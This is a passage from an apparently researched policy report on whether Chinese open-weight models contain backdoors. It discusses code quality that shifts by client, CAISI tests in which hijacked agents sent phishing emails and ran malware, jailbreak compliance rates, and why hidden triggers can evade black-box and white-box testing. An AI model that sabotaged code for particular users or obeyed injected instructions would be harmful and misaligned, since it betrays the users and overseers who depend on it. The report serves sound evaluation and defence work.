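If the gaps are real, a planted backdoor is one possible cause. Sabotage would be hard to detect if it only modestly increased ordinary mistakes, but the pattern in the data makes a backdoor less likely. An attacker would gain little from raising the share of hackable apps from 59% to 70%, since most were already hackable. Uren (2026) points out in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that anyone using the code would need other safeguards even in the best case. Code that doesn't run, such as R1's invalid PHP, would also attract attention.

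R1's highest reported rate is also hard to explain with a backdoor. According to the Washington Post, 42.1% of its answers were unsafe when the control system was to be run by the Islamic State. China's government has no particular reason to treat that group as a rival of the Communist Party, and Western models refuse to help the group at all. It seems more likely that R1 linked the name with danger and wrote worse code as a result.

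CrowdStrike's preferred explanation is close to this. Training to satisfy China's content rules may have taught R1 to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, which may then have affected its code. The company compares this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly elsewhere. Political habits do seem to spread to other subjects. CEIAS, a Central European think tank, cites a study that found Communist Party slogans in R1's answers about culture and tourism. A half-suppressed refusal, like the one in MiniMax's reasoning, could also lead to careless work.

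This explanation fits the results for Tibet and Falun Gong better than those for an American defense contractor, since China's content rules don't cover ordinary work for American companies. Training that discouraged military assistance might explain poor code for defense clients, but it should then also worsen code for the Chinese contractor. Kimi is also hard to explain this way, because Booz Allen found that it refused politically sensitive requests, yet its code was no worse for a US agency.

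The prompt may affect code quality for reasons unrelated to Chinese politics. A model told that it is working for a defense contractor might write a longer, more elaborate program, with more places for mistakes. It may also have learned from public code to associate certain regions or industries with worse code. The Washington Post listed uneven training data among the possible explanations.

Western models also respond to irrelevant details about people. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B write more than 35,000 programs for users described by 18 combinations of nationality, gender and experience. Compared with a neutral prompt, these descriptions lowered Gemini's rate of correct answers by an average of 1.5 percentage points and raised GPT-OSS's by 3.4 to 5.7. Gemini's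 drop doesn't show that Google sabotaged the code. The researchers found no systematic pattern in security flaws, which is some evidence that irrelevant context doesn't generally affect code security. But they used programming puzzles, which offer few opportunities for the flaws found in websites, and didn't test politically sensitive organizations.

*WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that changing a prompt's instructions could change how secure the resulting code was, by amounts that varied from model to model. Models made outside China also commonly write insecure code. Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report tested four leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw that each task was designed to provoke (reported in Lagonsin, 2026, *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*). The security company Checkmarx paid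 for Kabanov's study.

Noise could explain most of CrowdStrike's Tibet example and the smaller changes in Booz Allen's chart. It explains Hirundo's gaps and Qwen3-Coder's 130% rise less well, since two companies found that the same model family did worse for American clients. But Hirundo set out to test Booz Allen's claim and borrowed one of its neutral prompts, so the two studies share some assumptions. The evidence currently favors a mixture of noise, context effects and side effects of political training over deliberate sabotage.

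### An experiment that could tell them apart

A better experiment would test three Chinese and three Western open-weight models on 100 BaxBench tasks, chosen at random so that nobody could pick the ones with the largest gaps. It would also test the version of each model from before post-training, where the developer has published it, with a prompt format that version can follow.

Each model would write code for 12 clients. Some would be defense contractors from the United States, China, India and Brazil. Others would be groups that different governments have banned or condemned, such as Falun Gong in China, the Gülen movement in Turkey and Jehovah's Witnesses in Russia. A Scientology group would be a rough equivalent for Western models, whose training data contains plenty of criticism of Scientology. Another client would be an invented religious group, described as banned in China in half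 the prompts and as banned in Turkey in the other half. The remaining clients would be neutral, such as a football club and a restaurant.

Detecting a 5-point rise reliably takes about 2,000 programs per client, or 20 attempts at each task. Twelve clients would require 24,000 programs per model, fewer than CrowdStrike collected. Automated attacks would test whether each program was vulnerable, and software would remove the client's name before any human or AI graders saw the program. The researchers would count refusals and broken programs separately and record the length of the code. Before starting, they would publish the main comparisons they planned to make and the statistical test, which would compare clients task by task and correct for the number of comparisons.

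They would then retrain the Chinese models in two ways. One copy would get the kind of honesty training that Casademunt and colleagues gave Qwen, without any examples of code. The other would receive the same amount of training on unrelated material. This second copy is needed because any retraining might change how a model writes code. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Where a gap should appear | What honesty training should do |
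|---|---|---|
| Noise or biased grading | Nowhere consistent, once automated attacks replace the graders | Nothing consistent |
| Context effect | In Western models too, or for similar clients from any country | Little |
| Side effect of censorship training | Mainly after post-training, for subjects the Chinese models avoid | Shrink the gap more than unrelated training does |
| Planted backdoor | For particular clients but not closely matched ones, possibly with the same unusual flaw each time | Possibly nothing |

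The gap could have several causes at once, and a skilled attacker could make a backdoor look like one of the others. Sabotage would be much more plausible if the gap appeared only for American defense contractors, survived honesty training and repeatedly involved the same exploitable flaw. Proving it would still require the developer's own records.

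## Government tests of Chinese open-weight models

Outsiders rarely see a Chinese developer's records, but a government can download an open-weight model and test it on its own computers. Most of the published results come from CAISI, the testing body within the US Commerce Department. President Trump told CAISI in his AI Action Plan to evaluate leading Chinese models, and CAISI's duties include assessing security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in AI from rival countries. CAISI published five evaluations between September 2025 and July 2026, the last with Britain's AI Security Institute.

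### Five evaluations

CAISI started with DeepSeek, comparing three of its models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a summary from NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also tried to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in material they read while working for a user. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, obeyed the hidden instructions 12 times as often as American ones, on average. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords in a simulated environment. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safety training, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.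 DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

CAISI next evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results in December 2025. It called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI repeated the narrative test, this time in four languages, and reported nothing about hijacking or jailbreaks.

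CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capability and cost. DeepSeek reported benchmark results level with those of American models about two months old, while CAISI put the model about eight months behind. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, including two that developers could not have trained on. V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

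The most thorough security tests were on GLM-5.2, from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes attempts to hijack the model through emails, calendar entries and documents. None of 31 publicly known hijacking methods worked. CAISI then used software that kept devising new attacks, and GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that asked it to turn a software flaw into a working attack without stating a malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than R1-0528, so vulnerability to hijacking probably depends more on a developer's effort than on its country.

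*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* appeared on July 23, 2026, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and before the company was due to publish the model's parameters. The two institutes ran only a few hacking tests, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting a simulated attack on a company network. It completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

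| Model | Published | Capability | Hijacking and jailbreaks | Chinese government narratives | Hidden triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Yes | No | Yes, in four languages | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Hacking only | No | No | No |

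For the GLM-5.2 tests, CAISI downloaded the parameters from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on its own servers. It did not use Z.ai's or DeepSeek's online services, and it warns that tests of those services might give different results. Testing on its own servers helps in looking for planted behavior, because the developer never sees the prompts and so can't change the model's answers during a test. But the results apply only to the files CAISI downloaded. A company could run a different version on its own service without foreign users of its app knowing.

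### How the narrative test works

Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) describes the narrative test as a set of "politically sensitive questions". The questions come with what CAISI calls narrative flags, which mark Communist Party talking points that might appear in an answer. A model's score is the average percentage of these talking points that it agrees with per question. For example, if a question had four flags and the model agreed with one, its answer would score 25%.

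In the original version of the test, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. V3.1 was therefore roughly twice as likely as the American models to agree in English and at least four times as likely in Chinese. The headline figure of "four times as many" compares two fairly small percentages.

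CAISI added questions and flags before testing Kimi K2 Thinking, so the later scores can't be compared with the earlier ones. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic. In Chinese it was about as censored as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

Kimi could have scored 26% by agreeing with every talking point on a few subjects or with one talking point on many, so the score doesn't mean that about a quarter of its answers were propaganda. A flat refusal would seem to score zero because it agrees with nothing, so the test could miss a model that censors mainly by declining to answer. Some of the American models' 2% to 3% may come from grading mistakes or from answers that repeat official phrases the models learned from the web. A Chinese model's score is therefore more informative when compared with those rates than with zero.

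### Kimi's different answers in Chinese and English

CAISI doesn't explain why Kimi's answers depend so much on the language. The most likely reason is post-training. China's content rules require a chatbot offered to the Chinese public to pass tests on political questions, and a company would naturally write most of its training examples for those tests in Chinese. Training in one language carries over only partly to others, so the English answers could stay close to what the model learned from English text.

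Some of the gap may come from Chinese web text in the training data. Waight and colleagues found that American models also described China more favorably when asked in Chinese. But the American models scored only 2% to 3% on the original version of CAISI's test, so Chinese web text alone probably doesn't explain a score of about 26%.

Moonshot may also have copied some of its English answers from American models. US security agencies allege that it used output from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. If much of that output was in English, it could have made Kimi's English answers more like GPT-4o's. This is speculative, because nobody outside Moonshot knows what the output contained.

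Moonshot has published the version of Kimi K2 that had only been through pre-training, so researchers could test these explanations on it. If that version already showed the gap, the gap would be mostly inherited, but if only the finished model showed it, Moonshot's post-training would have caused it.

An evaluator who asked only in English, Spanish or Arabic would have concluded that Kimi was nearly uncensored. The language of the question worked like a trigger, although Moonshot may not have intended that. By contrast, Reporters Without Borders found almost no difference between languages in DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen, but it tested them with the companies' own filters in place.

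### Tests in Taiwan and Europe

Taiwan's National Security Bureau published its own tests of five Chinese chatbot apps, including DeepSeek, Doubao and Qwen, in November 2025. Each app failed between eight and 11 of 15 security checks, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model, such as collecting location data. The bureau also reported that the chatbots followed Beijing's position on Taiwan. Because it tested phone apps, its results don't show whether an answer came from the model's parameters or from a filter.

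European authorities have mostly acted on privacy. Italy's data protection authority restricted DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, and the Czech government banned DeepSeek's products from state offices that July. Both were mainly concerned about user data going to China, which they could establish without testing the model's behavior. Britain helped test Kimi K3's hacking ability, which is the main European contribution to public knowledge of how these models perform.

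### Weak safeguards, censorship and sabotage

A model can be weak, censored or sabotaged without having the other two problems, and each problem calls for different evidence. Officials often discuss the test results as if they were all evidence of one danger. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said DeepSeek's poor performance in the evaluation showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", according to NIST.

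A model with weak safeguards will help almost anyone. A hijacked DeepSeek agent follows hidden instructions whether they come from an American criminal or a Chinese spy. A state could plant a weakness, as the NSA apparently did with Dual_EC, but it would want one that only it could use. Common jailbreaks are available to everyone, so R1-0528's 94% compliance with malicious requests under such a jailbreak is better explained by a developer that spent little on safety.

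Censorship serves the Chinese government, and published rules require it. An evaluator can find it by asking the right questions in the right language. Censorship can mislead a student or a diplomat, but it doesn't show that a model will do bad work on other subjects.

A model with hidden hostile behavior might, for example, write a subtle security flaw whenever the code is for a US defense contractor. None of CAISI's five evaluations reports a test for this, and no other government seems to have published one. The closest public work is by the companies that compared the code Chinese models write for different clients. CAISI could run a similar comparison with little extra work, since it already has the models, the servers and its own programming benchmarks. It may already have done so without publishing the results.

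### The advisory on copied models

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, jointly issued a warning titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. Distillation is the practice of training one model on another's answers. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of collecting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They write that the companies did this "likely with Chinese government awareness", often through resellers who hid where the requests came from.

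Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. This is a reason to treat the advisory's details with some care, but it doesn't refute the general accusation.

The accusation is about theft and doesn't show that anyone planted a behavior in a Chinese model. The agencies also recommend that American companies "subtly alter responses" to anyone they suspect of copying. If a Chinese lab trained on the altered answers, that would be data poisoning. The stated aim is only to reduce what copiers gain, but a company could use the same method to plant a particular behavior. A company might also mistake an honest customer for a copier and give him worse answers without telling him. The agencies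 warn that Chinese companies already check the answers they collect for such countermeasures.

### Removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies

In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order requiring federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they already had. It also covers products that other companies built with DeepSeek's models, but does not apply to national security systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). A law passed in December 2025 had already restricted DeepSeek in intelligence agencies' systems.

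DHS is mainly concerned about the data users give DeepSeek. *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes the department's warning that information typed into DeepSeek's applications could provide "actionable intelligence" about Americans and government programs. The company's servers are in China, where intelligence agencies have broad legal authority over private companies. This is a good reason to keep officials off DeepSeek's own app. But the order also bans copies of the model that American companies run on their own servers without any connection to China, and the concern doesn't apply to those.

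DHS also states that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". According to Bot Mutiny, DHS cites research that found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, but the app is separate from the model. Malware is also different from a planted behavior. Some model file formats can run a hidden program when someone opens the file, and ordinary security software can look for that. A learned tendency to write bad code is part of the model's parameters, so a malware scanner would not find it.

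The order is dated July 24, almost three months before it became public. Agencies had 60 days from its issue to request an exception, which CISA would consider if they gave a "compelling justification". If the 60 days began on July 24, they ended on September 22, before the order was public.

The day after the notice became public, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed "overstretching" the idea of national security and would protect its companies' legitimate rights, according to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). She did not address the technical claims in the remarks ABC quoted, and DeepSeek did not immediately comment.

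### The House report of November 2026

The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), which also describes American vendors' sales of training data to Chinese labs, is mainly about American companies' use of Chinese models. It announces the result of an inquiry that the two committees began in April. The committees requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (the maker of the coding tool Cursor), all of which use Chinese models.

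The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee compare these models with equipment from China's Huawei and ZTE. Small American phone carriers kept buying that equipment after a warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The committees argue that a model would be harder to remove than a radio on a cell tower, because a company can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

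The committees' fifth finding comes closest to a claim of planted behavior. They warn that Chinese models may behave in ways "ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is equally true of models from everywhere else. The report has a classified annex, so the committees may know of evidence they can't publish.

Much of the danger they describe in public is misuse. They write that, for a few thousand dollars, someone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's latest model, which is very good at hacking. They also cite attacks on South Korean banks in the fall of 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attacks show what people can do with a capable open model, and an equally capable American open-weight model could have served the attacker just as well. They aren't evidence that DeepSeek wanted the banks attacked.

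The report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, testing them systematically, and creating an American open-weight alternative, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The committees also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Without one, an agency that has to remove everything built with DeepSeek may not know what to remove.

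### Why a model can pass and still have a backdoor

CAISI had the parameters of several of these models, but its published results all come from giving the models prompts and grading what they did. These are black-box tests. Such tests are good at finding common behaviors. If a model misbehaves in a fraction q of conversations, the chance that n random test conversations all miss it is

(1 − q)^n

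With q at one in 10,000 and n at 30,000, the chance of seeing no sabotage is about 5%. A tester who saw none in 30,000 conversations could therefore be fairly confident that it happens less than once in 10,000, provided real conversations resemble the test.

A backdoor does not meet that condition, because the trigger may not appear until the attacker supplies it. If the trigger is five words, each from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10^20 possibilities. A tester who tried a billion every second would need more than 3,000 years to try them all. Lamerton and Roger's experiments showed that questioning alone rarely exposes even a narrow loyalty.

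A tester can do much better by guessing the trigger. If a Chinese agency wanted to sabotage American defense software, the trigger would probably be some sign that the code was for the American military, which can be written in a limited number of ways. If the behavior appeared in half of such requests, 20 attempts would miss it only about once in a million times, so it makes sense to test the obvious clients and principals first. Passing would rule out only strong effects from the triggers the tester had thought of, because detecting a small rise in ordinary coding mistakes takes thousands of programs.

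### What looking inside the model adds

A government that has a model's parameters can also examine what happens inside it. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. An evaluator can feed the same text to two models and compare their activations. If the developer has published both the pre-trained and finished versions of a model, the differences between their activations show what post-training changed.

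Julian Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model on a narrow subject left a trace in its activations, even when the model was reading unrelated text. Amplifying the trace made the model produce text similar to the training data. An evaluator might therefore discover the subject of hidden training without knowing the trigger. But the trace became weaker when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training, and a careful attacker could do the same.

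Evaluators can also compare models from different developers. In early 2026, Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken used software that searches two models for internal patterns found in only one of them. Although they hadn't set it to look for politics, it found a pattern connected with Communist Party positions in an Alibaba model and one connected with American exceptionalism in a Meta model. Such a search might find a loyalty that nobody had thought to ask about, which a list of test questions can't do.

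White-box comparison can also miss backdoors. If none of the text contains the trigger, the part of the model that responds to it may stay inactive. An evaluator could compare the parameters directly, without any text, but post-training changes billions of them for legitimate reasons. If someone poisoned the pre-training data, both versions would contain the backdoor and the comparison might show nothing. Finding a pattern also doesn't show whether anyone put it there deliberately.

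### The testers' own interests

CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American business, and Lutnick used its first evaluation to declare that "American AI dominates". The narrative test counts only the Chinese government's talking points, so a perfectly neutral model and one that repeated every American government talking point would both score zero. Taiwan's National Security Bureau serves a government that Beijing wants to replace, and the House committees recommend public support for American competitors of the models they criticize. China's foreign ministry was defending one of the country's best-known companies.

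These interests are a reason to check CAISI's methods, and CAISI makes this easier than most. It names many of its benchmarks, publishes margins of error and reports results that don't suit Lutnick's message. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but in 2026 it found that V4 Pro usually cost less. It also found that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well. Outsiders can repeat tests on the same open-weight models, although several of CAISI's benchmarks are private.

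### Ban by origin, test first or treat every model alike

People who want to restrict models by origin can use the limits of testing to support their case. If no test can rule out a backdoor, and Chinese law may oblige a company to help the country's intelligence services, then a government should not use the company's models for anything important. A ban is also easier to carry out before a model has spread through hundreds of products. The DHS order and the proposed ban on Chinese models in federal contracts both follow this reasoning.

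However, this argument also counts against American models. Nobody can rule out a backdoor in those either, and a foreign agent or poisoned web page could reach an American lab. The DHS order relies on the same 2018 supply chain law that the Pentagon used against Anthropic, when the government also argued that it could not see inside the model. A ban based on origin also treats a model running on a disconnected server the same as an app that sends everything to China.

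A government that tested models first could ban them for things they had been shown to do. CAISI's results would support some such restrictions. For example, an agency could have refused to let R1-0528 read agency email because hijackers controlled the model so easily, and still have considered GLM-5.2. But a model with a well-hidden backdoor would pass the tests, and developers release new models faster than CAISI can examine them thoroughly. Three of CAISI's five evaluations left out the narrative test, and three reported nothing on hijacking.

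Others would hold every developer to the same standard. Matsuoka refuses to treat a model's country of origin as evidence of a backdoor, and Uren advises using safeguards with AI-written code whatever its source. Both positions fit this approach. Its main advantage is that the same checks could catch a disloyal employee, a poisoned dataset or a model's loyalty to an American official. Its main difficulty is that the risks are not equal, because an American court can hear a company's complaint about a government order, as Anthropic's case shows, while Chinese law names no independent body that would do the same for DeepSeek.

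The best policy probably depends on what the model is for. An agency sorting public comments can run almost any model on its own servers and check a sample of the results. For code in a weapons system, it would make sense to require training records, white-box tests and human review from every developer, and to exclude those that can't provide them. Chinese companies would almost certainly fail to meet these requirements, and some American ones might too.
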